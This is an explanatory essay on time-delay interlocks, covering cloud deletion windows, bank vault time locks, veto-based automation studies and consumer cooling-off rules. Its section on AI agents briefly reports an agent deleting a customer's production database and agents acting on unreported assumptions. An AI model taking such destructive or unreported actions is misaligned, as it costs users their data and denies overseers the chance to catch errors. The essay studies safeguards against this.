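# Time-delay interlocks, from bank vault time locks to pending-deletion windows

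## What a time-delay interlock is and what it needs to work

An administrator at a company that rents computing from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, schedules the wrong encryption key for deletion. Once the key is gone, nobody can read the data it encrypted, so AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting it. During that time, the administrator or a colleague with the same rights can cancel the deletion and return the key to use.

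A time-delay interlock is a device that forces a wait of this kind. An interlock is a mechanism that makes a step impossible until some condition holds. A microwave oven has one on its door. Some cars have one on the fuel cap, so the engine does not start until the cap is in place (Wan and Bolton, *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*). In a time-delay interlock, the condition is that a set time has passed. The window is the time between the request for an irreversible step and its execution, during which someone can still cancel. A key or database is pending deletion during its window.

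Wan and Bolton's analysis gives a reason to delay a dangerous command instead of blocking it. They compare an interlock, which fixes the order in which actions may happen, with a lockout, which blocks only the wrong actions and leaves people freer. They advise engineers to choose the least restrictive device that works, which is often the lockout. But a lockout works only if the wrong actions differ from the right ones. When every action in the error also belongs to the correct task, only order and context separate the two, and an interlock is the only option left. Deletion is like this, because the same command destroys the wrong database or clears out an old one, depending on the name in it. A delay does not distinguish between them either. It holds up every deletion, including the correct ones, and relies on someone to spot the wrong ones before they run.

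### Prompts, approvals and vetoes

A confirmation prompt ("Are you sure?") is much weaker than a time delay because the same person answers it immediately, while still holding the same mistaken belief. Someone who wrongly thinks they are deleting the test database will confirm the deletion.

A time-delay interlock also differs from an approval rule, under which a step happens only if someone agrees to it. Under the interlock, the step goes ahead after the delay unless someone with the authority to stop it cancels it, which is called a veto. If nobody reads the message about a pending database deletion, the deletion goes ahead under the interlock but not under an approval rule.

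Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels, from human control to full automation, and one level gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the scale mainly to criticize it for treating more automation as necessarily less human control. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" systems, which cannot complete any task without human confirmation, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, which work more or less by themselves under normal conditions. A time-delay interlock is a human-on-the-loop arrangement that guarantees the human a minimum time to intervene.

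An approval rule is safe when nobody responds, but using it everywhere would produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, counted how often a gate on hard-to-undo steps would have stopped to ask for approval in 1,209 recorded runs of an AI system doing harmless work. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody actually received the requests. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. A veto rule requires less work, since the right response to most notices is to do nothing. It probably doesn't avoid the problem altogether, because someone who gets forty notices a week and never needs to cancel anything will stop opening them.

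### Three purposes of a wait

People make others wait for at least three purposes, and discussions of delays often run them together.

A delay can make theft or coercion pointless. A bank vault with a time lock stays shut until a preset number of hours has passed, even for someone with the right combination, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. This works without anyone watching, as long as the delay is longer than the robber can risk staying.

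A wait can also give the person who acted time to reconsider, as when a buyer has a few days to back out of a contract. Nobody needs to notify the buyer, who already knows what they signed, but the wait has an effect only if the buyer changes their mind.

The wait can also give someone else time to notice an error. This is the purpose that needs a watcher, so it depends on events outside the device. A message must reach someone, who must read it, decide that the action is a mistake and cancel it.

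A single window can serve more than one of these purposes. AWS advises customers to use the waiting period to make sure they no longer need the key, and lets them set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use it, so the same period allows for both second thoughts and watching. But success at one purpose is poor evidence for another. A lock that has frustrated robbers for a century gives no reason to think that a colleague would spot a clerk's mistake. The purposes also require different designs. A delay meant to stop robbers works best if nobody can interfere with it, while one meant for watching must let the watcher cancel the step but never bring it forward.

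### What a watcher needs

For a wait to give somebody else a chance to catch an error, five things have to be true:

- Every route to the irreversible step passes through the wait.
- Somebody receives word that the step is pending.
- That person can see what is wrong with it.
- They have the authority and the means to cancel.
- They do so before the window closes.

The conditions work as a chain, so four out of five is no better than none.

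A bypass route is a command, setting or interface that produces the same irreversible result without the wait. It can go unnoticed even when the window itself works well. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, had a 48-hour window for deleted storage volumes. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is an April 2026 report from a customer who had deleted the wrong one of two volumes, losing the production data, and wanted it back. A Railway employee answered that the window covered only deletions made through the dashboard, the company's website for customers. The customer had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and final. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through that interface would now "soft-delete" for 48 hours too. A soft delete hides or disables data but keeps it recoverable for a set time.

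Systems usually send a message to announce a pending step. Some also give a cruder signal by making the resource unusable as soon as the step is scheduled. Anything that depends on the resource then fails while recovery is still possible, and the failure alerts people to the pending step.

It also matters who gets the message. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, another Railway customer, egartei5, noticed an accidental deletion while the data was still intact and asked on the company's forum for someone to stop it. The automated reply pointed to a restoration link emailed to the workspace's administrator. If someone else spots the mistake, they have to find the administrator before the deletion can be cancelled.

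The conditions about sight and authority closely resemble two in the literature on supervising AI. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a system needs four things to be effective. One is "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, of the situation, the possible interventions and what each would do. A notice that gives only a volume's serial number doesn't tell most readers enough, and even an expert may have to investigate further. AWS, for example, keeps no count of the data that a key has encrypted. Another is "causal power", the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, or a workplace where nobody acts on what the overseer does.

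The remaining two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, are not listed separately above, and perhaps they should be. A person who is able to cancel may still not do so, because the job is so dull that their attention has wandered or because they want the step to go ahead. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the same four conditions and concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly. It suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

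These requirements are demanding, but undoing the step afterwards requires more. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program undoing the step must already have the power to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public message fails the third requirement however quickly its sender deletes it. Private files can be difficult too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy brought back the old contents but erased work that someone else had added since. Cancelling a step before it happens avoids most of these problems because little or nothing has changed yet.

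### The inequality

The condition about time can be put as an inequality:

> time to be notified + time to understand + time to cancel < window

The first two terms together are the detection time, which runs from the mistaken request until a person recognises the mistake.

Nuclear engineers use nearly the same calculation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, is a method for estimating how often operators fail at a task. Its system time window runs from the start of an event until the action would no longer help. The time available is this window minus the delay before operators receive and acknowledge a cue. The time required is the time to detect, understand and decide, plus the time to carry out the action. The time required must be shorter than the time available, and adding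 the delay to both sides gives the inequality above.

In the method, the delay ends when operators *acknowledge* the cue, so for a time-delay interlock, an email counts from when someone reads it, not when it is sent. The method also treats both times as distributions and uses them to calculate the chance that time runs out. A window that is long enough for the average case can still fail often if the slow cases are very slow. The method separately estimates the chance that people make a mistake despite having enough time, which a longer window won't reduce.

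Take a 48-hour window. At 18:00 on a Friday a program requests the deletion of the wrong database, and within a minute an email goes to the administrator's work address. The window closes at 18:00 on Sunday. The administrator opens the email at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the request. Allow three hours to work out what the database was for and one more to cancel:

> 63 + 3 + 1 = 67 hours, against a window of 48

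The database had been gone for 15 hours before anyone read the warning. If the same request had come on a Tuesday evening, the administrator would have read the email after 15 hours and finished after 19, with more than a day to spare.

On these assumptions, any request made between 18:00 on Friday and 13:00 on Saturday expires before the administrator can finish on Monday. That period is 19 of the 168 hours in a week, about 11%. It matters little for mistakes made by office staff, who are at home then, but more for software that runs all night.

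Lengthening the window to 72 hours would cover this weekend, but not one with a public holiday on the Monday, when the total comes to 91 hours. Shortening the first term would help more. A phone alert to an engineer on duty cuts it from 63 hours to a few minutes, and a 48-hour window is then ample, provided that the engineer is allowed to cancel.

### Why AI agents make the question pressing

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services. A language model produces a request, such as to read a file or run a database command. The software around the model executes the request and returns the result, and the model then produces the next request. This can go on for a long time without a person reading any of it, which Shi and DiFranzo point out is part of what the customer is paying for. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement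 of research priorities from an international group of AI safety researchers, warns that agents' failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene.

All three terms on the left side of the inequality concern people, such as how soon they read their email, and do not depend on the agent's speed. But a faster agent removes the informal pause that used to come before a person ran a command. "A human hesitates before a bad command," Railway wrote when it extended its window. "An agent calls the next tool." A fixed window restores a pause, and its length is the same whether a person or an agent made the request.

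It is less clear that anyone uses such a pause for second thoughts when the requester is an agent. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Railway had reason to emphasise the agent's part, because an agent had just deleted a customer's production database through the interface that lacked a window. The claim is also an impression, not a measured result. If it is roughly right, though, a delay mostly fails to serve the second of the three purposes for agents, and its usefulness depends on a watcher.

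The watcher's job gets harder too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent missing some information typically makes an assumption without reporting or logging it, then bases later steps on it. Whoever opens the notice has to reconstruct why the agent asked for the deletion before they can tell whether it was a mistake, which lengthens the middle term of the inequality.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a given agent meets the conditions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40 of them, the point at which someone could stop a consequential action beforehand in 6, and a way to recover afterwards in 2. The documents were hand-picked and one person did the main coding of them, and the systems may well have controls that their makers have not described.

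## Bank time locks and delay safes, from 1831 to today

In the 1860s American banks replaced the key locks on their vaults with combination locks. A patient thief could copy a key. Outlook's *Safe Makers and Safe Breakers*, a magazine history from 1929, describes how the burglar Langdon Moore made over a hundred skeleton keys to rob one bank in Concord, Massachusetts. A combination lock had no key to copy, and guessing the combination was impractical. According to a 1938 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past, a dial with 100 numbers and four tumblers has 100 million combinations, which would take 190 years to try at one a minute.

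But bank cashiers knew the combinations, so gangs began breaking into their houses after midnight and threatening or torturing them until they revealed the numbers or came to the bank and opened the vault. Outlook dates the worst of these "masked burglaries" to between 1867 and 1875.

James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, first tried requiring two people to open a door. Hagley, a museum in Delaware, holds the model for his patent of December 1868, which put two locks on one door and gave each person a different combination. He later conceded that this wasn't enough, since a gang could bring both people to the bank. He next turned to the time lock, which also kept out the bank's own staff.

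### The locks before Sargent's

Time locks predate Sargent, although sellers of his locks sometimes write as if he invented them. The best source for the dates, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1890 patent decision in *Yale Lock Manufacturing Co. v. Berkshire National Bank*, cites an English patent that W. Rutherford obtained on 14 April 1831. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, Francis Pye showed a time lock at a New York fair in 1851, but no bank installed it.

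Amos Holbrook and Henry Fish patented their time lock in Massachusetts on 28 April 1857. Two banks, in Milford and Holliston, began using Holbrook's lock the following year, but he made fewer than a dozen. Bankers disliked a lock that "barred friend as well as foe", as *The Glory Of American Locks* in Invention & Technology puts it. The wave of kidnappings that might have persuaded them began about ten years later.

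Sargent fitted a time lock at the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, on 26 May 1874, according to Safeguard Safes, a dealer. Holbrook's lock came sixteen years earlier, although the dealer calls Sargent's the first on a bank vault. The 1874 date is plausible because, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, Sargent applied for a patent seventeen days before, on 9 May. He didn't get the patent until 25 September 1877, after a rejection, a new application and a contest with rival inventors, so its date is a poor guide to when banks first had the lock. The Morrison bank kept its lock for nearly forty years.

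Sargent's time lock was the first to sell in significant numbers, though many bankers initially ridiculed it and he had to campaign to win them over. In 1874 his firm, Sargent & Greenleaf, charged about $400 for the lock, which could be as much as the safe itself cost. In 1877 the firm agreed with its main competitor, Yale, to share the market and fix prices.

### How the lock works

A vault door has several heavy bolts joined to one bar, and a handle on the outside draws the bar back. Sargent's patent, which the Supreme Court reprinted, puts two separate locks on the door, an ordinary combination lock and a time lock. Each can block the bar by itself. A night with the time lock goes like this:

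1. At closing time, with the door still open, the cashier turns the dial of each clock back from 0 to the number of hours the vault should stay shut. The same turn winds the clock's spring, so nobody can set the lock and forget to wind it.
2. The cashier then sets the blocking piece, a small rotating part with a notch in its edge. While the door bolts are drawn back, a tongue on their bar sits in this notch. The blocking piece has an outer and an inner half joined by a spring. The cashier turns the outer half until a catch holds it, and the tongue keeps the inner half from following.
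3. The cashier shuts the door and throws the bolts. The tongue slides out of the notch, the spring snaps the inner half round, and solid metal now stands in the tongue's path. The bolts cannot come back.
4. Overnight the clocks turn the dials forward. When a dial reaches 0, a pin on its face pushes the catch aside. A spring or a counterweight turns the blocking piece until the notch faces the tongue again.
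5. The vault is still locked. The cashier dials the combination and pulls back the bolts with the handle.

The combination lock in the last step made up for a weakness in earlier clock locks, which opened at the set hour for anybody. Sargent pointed out in his 1874 application that burglars who learned the hour could tie up the bank's officers and wait.

Other inventors had joined a clock to a combination lock in a single mechanism, so a blow to the combination lock could wreck the clock. Sargent kept the two separate, so a burglar could punch the combination lock out of the door without disturbing the time lock, which had no dial or keyhole on the outside and needed no opening through the steel. Attackers can attack digital storage by changing its clock, but nobody outside a closed vault could reach the clock in Sargent's lock.

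From 1877 Sargent & Greenleaf used a simpler blocking piece that dropped to the bottom of the case under its own weight when the time was up. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, another page by the same collector, attributes much of the firm's success to this part because it relied only on gravity.

### Stopped clocks

If a time lock's clock stops, the dial never reaches 0 and the vault stays shut, which the trade called a lock-out. Holbrook and Fish, in *Improvement in chronometric locks*, reported that clocks stopped "not unfrequently" in locks that had only one, and that the door then stayed locked for good unless the maker had left some way to pick it. Their patent therefore used two or more clocks, any of which could release the bolt, and Sargent did the same.

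A second clock helps a lot if the two fail independently. If each stops on one night in 1,000, both stop on the same night about once in a million nights. But real clocks in one case share risks, such as a technician who oils both or an explosion that shakes both, so they would stop together more often than that.

Because either clock can release the bolt, having two roughly doubles the chance that a fast-running clock will release it early. The makers evidently preferred that risk to a late release, which left the bank without its money in the morning, because the combination lock was still in place after an early one.

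Joseph Hall of Cincinnati sold a cheaper lock with one clock and an override for lock-outs. *Hall and Consolidated Time lock Company, Cincinnati, Ohio* explains that the owner telegraphed the normal combination to the company and received a second one that opened the door. Hall's competitors warned in advertisements that robbers could use the override. They probably exaggerated, since the company presumably answered telegrams only in business hours and a gang would have wanted the override at night. *Lewis Lillie Model 1* describes another single-clock lock, from 1877, with a ratchet and worm gear for getting in if the clock failed.

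The large makers instead added clocks. Sargent & Greenleaf introduced a three-clock lock in the late 1880s. A technician could take one clock away for repair while the other two kept the lock running. From 1895, the technician could swap in a replacement.

According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, nobody has ever documented a lock-out with a properly maintained mechanical lock that had two or more clocks. The claim depends heavily on the phrase "properly maintained", since anyone can blame a lock-out on bad maintenance after the fact. Bankers at the time were less sure, and paid about $10 a year for an inspection and another $5 for insurance against a lock-out. Makers tried electronic time locks from the 1970s, but these did lock owners out when batteries and other parts failed, and many large vaults still use clockwork.

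### Sundays and holidays

A bank that closes at six on Saturday evening and opens at nine on Monday morning needs its lock to hold for 39 hours, so Sargent marked his first dials up to 48. The springs turned out to be too weak to run that long. The firm had to write to the few banks that already had the lock, telling them not to set it above 46, and then replaced the dials. If a bank had set the full 48, both clocks could have stopped before reaching 0, since the second had the same weak spring as the first.

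A 46-hour time lock could cover an ordinary Sunday but not a Sunday followed by a holiday, which required 63 hours on the same timetable. Holbrook and Fish had planned for this in 1857 with clocks that ran for three days. Sargent & Greenleaf introduced a 66-hour version in 1878, and 72 hours became standard by 1886. Banks could also buy 96-hour locks and eventually 120-hour ones. In 1929 the longest-running version of one model cost $477.77, compared with $311.10 for the standard one.

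Samuel Little of Massachusetts patented a different solution in January 1874, some months before Sargent's first application. His clocks ran continuously instead of stopping at 0. They turned a wheel once a day, and a gap in its rim let a lever drop at opening time and free the bolts. Two pairs of gears, with ratios of 3.5 and 2, drove a second wheel at one-seventh of that speed, so it turned once a week. A raised section on the weekly wheel held the lever up every Sunday while the gap passed beneath it, keeping the vault shut all day.

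The advantage, Little wrote, was that nobody had to remember to set the lock differently on Saturday. Yale, which owned his patent, sold a "Sunday Attachment" for about $50 extra. For other holidays, someone still had to turn the wheel by hand.

### Northampton, 1876

Around midnight on 25 January 1876, five masked men entered the house of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, and tied up the seven people in it. According to Moffett's *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons*, Whittelsey first gave the robbers a false combination, but he couldn't repeat it when they told him to. They beat and choked him for three hours and held revolvers to his head, and towards four in the morning he gave them the real one.

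The gang emptied the vault before the bank opened. Moffett puts the loss at about $1.25 million in money and securities, much of it left there by customers for safekeeping. Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note* gives $1.6 million. Whittelsey was badly bruised but survived.

The vault had a new lock that needed both a key and a combination, but neither account mentions a time lock. An employee of the company that installed the lock was secretly working with the gang and copied the key while pretending to adjust it. He and the bank's manager agreed that only the cashier should know the combination. This was the reverse of Sargent's idea from 1868, and it meant the robbers had to force the combination out of only one man.

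A time lock set for nine o'clock would have made Whittelsey's combination useless at four. It might also have spared him the beating, because the gang's safe expert had inspected the vault and would have known that the combination would not open it at that hour. The gang would presumably have picked another bank.

By October 1878, time locks had been on sale for more than a year and a half, but many banks still did not have them. That month, burglars at the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York handcuffed the janitor and his wife and made him give up the keys and the combination. They took $2,747,700 in bonds and $11,000 in cash, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*.

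### Cases where a time lock held, or people said it did

Clear examples of a robbery that a time lock defeated are harder to find, partly because a gang that knows about the lock stays away and leaves nothing to record. The best and earliest candidate is a burglary in 1858, the year the banks at Milford and Holliston installed Holbrook's lock. An Invention & Technology article by a curator of a lock collection in New York reports that the lock foiled the burglary, but doesn't describe the attempt. *A brief history of the time lock industry* reports that the Milford lock ran "without incident" for eight years. The two accounts are consistent if the burglary was at Holliston, or if "without incident" means only that the lock never broke down.

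The source of the story makes the 1878 Dexter case a weaker example than it first appears. On 22 February, a bank holiday, people found John Wilson Barron, treasurer of the savings bank in Dexter, Maine, handcuffed and gagged at the vault. He died soon afterwards. In the New England Historical Society's version, *Suicide or Murder*, a New York gang had bribed Barron to let them in, but he changed his mind. When they beat him, he told them that the vault was on a timer and would not open until morning, even with a key. They beat him again and left him wedged between the inner and outer doors.

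If that is right, the lock protected the money but not Barron. But Barron died without telling anyone what had happened, so only the robbers could have reported the conversation, and this account of it draws on a modern popular book. *Hero Or Suicide?*, printed in the Michigan Argus about a year after his death, says he refused to reveal a combination and doesn't mention a timer. It also reports a new theory that he had stolen from the bank himself and staged the scene. The Maine Historical Society puts the theft at about $1,000 and notes that a court convicted two men, who spent 13 years in prison before new evidence cleared them in 1900. The Dexter case is too uncertain to count as evidence either way.

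In two other robberies, the staff used the idea of a time lock without a working one. On the afternoon of 7 September 1876, the James gang raided the First National Bank of Northfield, Minnesota. Joseph Lee Heywood, the acting cashier, told them that the safe had a time lock and he couldn't open it. *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, explains that the safe was unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood and never tried the door. They shot him dead and left with $26.70, missing about $15,000.

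According to Plains Humanities, a young bank teller in Coffeyville, Kansas, told Grat Dalton in 1892 that the safe would not open for another ten minutes, although it was unlocked. Dalton waited. People in the square had already recognised the gang and were collecting guns from the hardware stores, and the delay gave them time to finish. Four of the robbers and four townspeople died in the gunfight.

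A time lock can discourage violence only if the robber knows about it and believes it works before he starts, but it sits on the inside of the door, where he can't see it. The robbers who killed Heywood did so even though they accepted that the safe would not open.

### Whether robbers changed their methods

Outlook credits the time lock with ending masked burglaries, reporting that attacks on staff in their homes fell and then stopped once bankers accepted Sargent's lock. The article gives no count of these attacks, and its dates need some caution because it puts the Manhattan robbery in 1876, two years early.

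The timing is also a problem, because Outlook dates the end of the wave to 1875, when very few banks could have had the lock. The collector's page on Sargent & Greenleaf estimates that the firm sold 150 to 200 of the version it introduced in 1876, and perhaps a thousand of that model by 1927, although Invention & Technology writes of "thousands". The robberies at Northampton and Manhattan also came after 1875.

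The loss of three leading bank robbers in the late 1870s could also account for a decline. A court sentenced two leaders of the Northampton gang to twenty years in prison, and George Leslie's associates murdered him in 1878. The police blamed Leslie for 80% of American bank robberies between 1869 and 1878. That figure is surely rough, but if a few people were responsible for most of the robberies, their removal would have reduced the number with or without new locks.

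The locks probably changed how thieves attacked the banks that had them. A combination extracted at midnight would not open the vault, so thieves had to go through the door or come back in the daytime. They used powder, then dynamite and nitroglycerine, until safe makers adopted a steel that resisted drills and explosives. They burned open 34 banks with cutting torches in 1913 and 234 in 1924. They also moved to easier targets. Outlook reports that while bank burglaries fell, thefts from safes in post offices, railway stations and shops "increased tremendously".

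Robberies during business hours also increased. The American Bankers' Association counted 1,033 daylight bank hold-ups from 1912 to 1924. Outlook's guess for 1885 to 1912 is no more than eight or ten, which seems too low, given that the Daltons tried to rob two banks in a single morning. The 1938 article reports 2,200 hold-ups in the previous ten years. Better vaults probably pushed some criminals towards hold-ups, but the same article notes that cars had also made it much easier to get away.

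### Delay locks for business hours

A time lock doesn't protect against a hold-up during business hours, because by then it has released the bolts and the cashier can open the vault. The 1915 US patent *Time-lock attachment* (Google Patents) adds a second device that delays reopening. In the morning, staff take out the cash they expect to need and shut the reserve back in the safe with this device set. Opening the safe again then takes, for example, half an hour, so a robber can't get the reserve sooner even if the cashier cooperates.

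A time lock opens at an hour set the evening before, while a time-delay lock starts counting down whenever someone enters the right code or combination. Staff can therefore still get to the money during the day if they plan ahead. Shops use time-delay safes for cash, and pharmacies use them for the drugs that robbers most want, usually with a delay of minutes.

At Coffeyville, ten minutes was longer than the robbers could safely stay, but Dalton waited. Any such delay can keep a robber in the shop with staff and customers until it ends. A notice on the door reduces that danger by warning robbers off, and a small float in the till reduces it by giving those who come in something to leave with.

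The case for delay safes in shops and pharmacies rests largely on this reasoning, and robbery counts can be misleading. Suppose a chain has 40 robberies in one city in a year, fits delay safes, and has 20 the next year. Chains tend to buy safes after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often better anyway. The police may also have caught a gang in the meantime, as they did after Northampton. Some robbers may have gone to a nearby competitor instead, just as thieves in the 1880s went from banks to post offices. To rule out these explanations, someone other than the chain or the safe's maker would have to count robberies over the same two years at similar shops without the safes and at neighbouring shops.

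Even a fall that survived those checks would be evidence about the effect on robbers, not about whether a delay helps people catch errors. A time lock doesn't allow a veto. If a cashier at seven on a Tuesday evening sets both dials to 40 hours instead of 14, the vault stays shut until eleven on Thursday morning. Even if the staff notice the mistake by nine on Wednesday, when the vault should have opened, they can't correct it.

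## Time to veto: automation experiments and cooling-off rules since the 1970s

Some automated systems, unlike a bank's time lock, allow a veto. The idea appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. At the fifth level of its ten-level automation scale, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, the computer carries out the action unless the human stops it in time.

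Automation researchers call the fifth level management by consent and the sixth management by exception. In these terms, an approval rule is management by consent and a veto window is a form of management by exception.

### Drones and airliners

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, in which software acts only after a person approves, with management by exception, in which it acts unless the person objects. Twelve people used each method, as well as manual control, to supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. For part of the group, 5% of the software's advice was wrong, and nobody had told them how reliable it was. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both other methods.

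The experiment is some evidence against relying on a veto, though it had only twelve participants, who were at their screens throughout. When someone is at the desk, asking for approval takes a few seconds. The experiment provides little evidence about a weekend when nobody is there.

Requiring an operator's consent doesn't guarantee that the operator checks the proposal, either. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed. Every descent contained a conflict, either between the goals of different clearances or between a sound clearance and the way the automation implemented it. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did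 particularly badly when the fault lay in the implementation.

The pilots were already in their seats, so notifying them took almost no time. The problem was the second term of the inequality, the time to understand. Mistaken deletions often resemble the conflicts that these pilots found hardest. "Delete the old test database" is a sensible instruction, but the program may pick the wrong database. An administrator who remembers agreeing to a clean-up may read the notice and see nothing odd. A longer window reduces the time pressure, which should help, but the notice still has to show which database will be deleted.

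### Slips and mistaken plans

Psychologists distinguish slips, in which someone carries out a good plan incorrectly, from mistakes, in which someone carries out a bad plan as intended. Deleting `orders` is a slip if the person meant to type `orders-test`, and a mistake if they chose to delete it because they wrongly believed nobody used it any more.

People notice slips more often than mistakes. James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) combines results from several earlier studies, in which people detected about 86% of their slips, about 73% of the mistakes they made by applying a familiar rule in the wrong situation, and about 70% of those they made while reasoning through an unfamiliar problem.

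David Woods found a much wider gap in 1984, when he analysed how nuclear power plant crews handled simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of the actions they had carried out wrongly. When they had misjudged the state of the plant, they never realised it until someone from outside the crew pointed it out.

A person can notice a slip because it produces a result they didn't expect, but after a mistake the result looks right. When `orders` disappeared from the list, the administrator saw what they had expected to see.

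This limits how much a longer window can achieve. The chance of catching an error is roughly

> share of errors that anyone would ever notice × share of those noticed before the window closes

and lengthening the window raises only the second factor. Suppose that a company's staff request 40 wrong deletions in a year, 20 through slips and 20 through mistaken beliefs, and that they detect them at the rates in Woods's simulations. They will eventually notice 10 of the slips and none of the mistakes. If a one-day window is long enough for half of those 10, it saves five databases. A week might save all 10. A year would save no more than that, because the remaining 30 depend on somebody else looking.

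The figure for cloud deletions is probably higher than zero. A crew in a simulated emergency has little time to look anything up, whereas an administrator with two days can ask who uses the database, if they have some reason to ask. For mistaken plans, notifying a second person is likely to help more than giving the first person another week.

### Three days to cancel a purchase

Lawmakers have given millions of people a similar window. In the 1960s, worried about door-to-door salesmen who used high-pressure tactics and wouldn't leave, they gave buyers time to reconsider after the salesman had gone. Britain passed such a law in 1964 and Michigan followed in 1965. A US federal rule giving buyers three days to cancel most door-to-door sales took effect in 1974.

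Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) tried to find out how often buyers used cooling-off rights. In 2010 his research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of those, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, and together they had handed out at least 162,546 notices.

Of the 155 respondents, 35% answered that no buyer ever cancelled within three days. Another 29% said that fewer than 1% of buyers did, and 8% said between 1% and 2%. Only 3% reported that at least 10% of their buyers cancelled.

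Among sellers who mentioned the right to cancel only in writing, 53% had never had a cancellation, compared with 27% of those who also told the buyer aloud. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Some clearly thought that telling buyers mattered, and one told the researchers that they tried not to bring it up in case it prompted a cancellation. A line near the end of a contract, like an automated email about a pending deletion, gives notice whether or not anyone reads it.

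The survey has weaknesses. Nearly nine in ten businesses declined to take part, and Sovern suspects that those who answered were more conscientious than the rest, so their customers had less to regret. The answers were also estimates, and nobody checked them against records.

The main objection is that a low cancellation rate doesn't show that the right has failed, since most buyers may have been happy. In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern himself suggests that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. He is more doubtful in his article, since a seller who loses one contract in a hundred has little reason to change.

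The cancellation rate doesn't show how well a cooling-off right works without the share of buyers who made a bad purchase. If 1% of buyers cancel and 2% made a bad purchase, the right helped half of those who needed it. If 30% made a bad purchase, it helped one in thirty. Judging a deletion window by how rarely people cancel has the same problem. A company that cancels two deletions a year may have careful staff, or it may have lost fifty databases that it would have wanted to keep.

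An earlier survey suggests that timing was much of the trouble. In 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission, the agency behind the 1974 rule, questioned more than 1,400 consumers. Many had bought something the rule covered, and about 80% of these buyers said they had been told of their right to cancel before they agreed to buy. None had used the rule. But about 82% hadn't received their purchase until after the three days were up, and very few had become unhappy with it by then. A 1969 study of Connecticut's one-day cooling-off period had similarly concluded that most buyers don't reconsider until the goods arrive, and that sellers know to delay delivery.

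The cooling-off period ended before most buyers had anything to judge. Clearer notice of the right to cancel would have helped only those who already had doubts. A deletion window has the same flaw if the database works normally until it is deleted.

Buyers may also grow attached to what they have chosen. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people mugs and others candy bars, then offered them a swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they were given, although they had owned it only briefly. The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) reports on an Australian study that a consumer group commissioned from Deakin University. People offered a cooling-off period in that study almost never cancelled, even when cancelling might have been in their interests. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t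 work* attributes this to apathy and other defences that stop people from changing their minds about something they feel they own.

The Australian researchers also found that salespeople used the cooling-off period to close sales. Hesitant customers are more likely to sign when told they can cancel later. A pending-deletion window could unintentionally have a similar effect. An administrator who knows that every deletion is recoverable for 30 days has less reason to check the name before confirming. If that makes mistaken requests more common, the window helps only if people cancel more of them than it causes.

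### Waiting for a handgun

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before taking the gun home. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, estimated the effect of these laws using every change in them between 1970 and 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point in those years.

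They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. If gun homicides fell by 20% in the adopting states and by 5% elsewhere, for example, the method would credit the law with the difference. In simplified form, their model is

> ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background checks + other factors

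where "waiting period" is 1 for a state that has one and 0 for a state that doesn't. The state effect absorbs anything lasting about a state, such as a long history of violence, and the year effect absorbs anything that affects the whole country at once. A β of about −0.19 means 17% fewer deaths, because e to the power −0.19 is about 0.83.

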